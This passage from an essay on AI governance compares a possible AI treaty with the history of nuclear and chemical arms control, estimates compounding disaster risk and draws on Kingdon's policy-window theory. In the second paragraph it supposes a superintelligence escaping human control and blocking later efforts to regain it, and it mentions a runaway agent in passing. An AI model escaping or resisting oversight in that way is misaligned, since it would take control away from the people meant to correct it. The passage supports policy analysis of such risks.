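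The close calls show what the world risked without an agreement, but not that an agreement was possible in 1946. Some late agreements also undid much of the earlier build-up. Under the chemical weapons treaty of 1993, countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and eventually destroyed them all, though the United States did not finish until 2023.

International control of AI may not be possible so late. A superintelligence that had escaped human control might not let anyone try again. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could also prevent its rivals from ever catching up, so there would never be a balance like the one that preceded the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

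How much this matters depends on the risk of waiting. The middle of the waits in the table is about 20 years. If the chance of an irreversible disaster were 1% a year, the chance over 20 years would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

A risk of 5% a year adds up to about 64% over 20 years, while a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to only about 2%. These rates are invented, but they show why people who agree about the history can disagree about a treaty. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1% a year has little reason to accept a hurried agreement that might ban the wrong things, as the 1899 Hague agreement did.

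Delay could also remove the means of control. Vermeer (2024) suggests in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that a structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Building a bomb in 1968 still required uranium or plutonium. MIRI used an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by two-thirds a year. If that continued for ten years, the same ability would need about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times less compute, and inspectors who watched only large data centres might have little left to control.

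### Kingdon's policy windows

In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon gave the most influential account of why governments sometimes change policy suddenly. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that he described three "streams" that move separately. In the problem stream, attention jumps to something people want fixed. In the policy stream, experts and officials slowly work out solutions. In the politics stream, changes in public mood or in government give leaders a motive to act. A policy window opens when the three come together, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

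A problem can gain attention in a day and lose it just as fast, while a workable solution can take years to develop. Its supporters have to show it is technically feasible, bring down its cost and make it acceptable to other experts, the public and elected leaders. Kingdon therefore thought solutions often have to exist before the problem gets attention. He also found that leaders may lose interest in a problem unless they know a solution exists.

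*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) recounts how later researchers divided the window in two. An issue first reaches the agenda during an "agenda window". A proposal then needs a "decision window", in which vetoes and bargaining matter more. This distinction fits 1946 well, because Hiroshima put international control on the agenda but there is little sign that a decision window opened in Moscow.

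A shock may not open an agenda window. Thomas Birkland, whose work Signé summarises, found that a shock's effect depends on existing public interest, on how clear the causes and harms are, and on whether organised groups are ready to act. The causes and harms were much clearer for Hiroshima than for the Hugging Face attack, and atomic scientists organised within weeks. The type of harm may matter too. Signé cites a 2024 study of the American Congress, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced legislators when it concerned the economy but not when it concerned ethics. Widespread job losses might therefore influence Congress more than another runaway agent would.

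The quick agreements in the table followed long preparation. The diplomats who finished the test ban in under two weeks could draw on five years of earlier talks. Governments had signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before the British scientists published their discovery.

Governments seem less ready for an AI crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) asked experts whether governments could use particular capabilities in time during various AI crises. In the vast majority of cases, the experts thought governments would need specific preparation to do so. The result is preliminary because it covers only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each.

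Kingdon developed his account by studying the American federal government. Researchers have since applied it in at least 65 countries, but a treaty between rivals needs a window to be open in each rival country at the same time. If the United States and China each had a suitable window in one year out of five, and the two were unrelated, both would be open in only one year out of 25. Shocks that frightened both governments would make the windows coincide more often. Even then, Chinese officials would need time to adapt the plan to their own politics. If only Americans had discussed it beforehand, those officials would have to start that work during the crisis.
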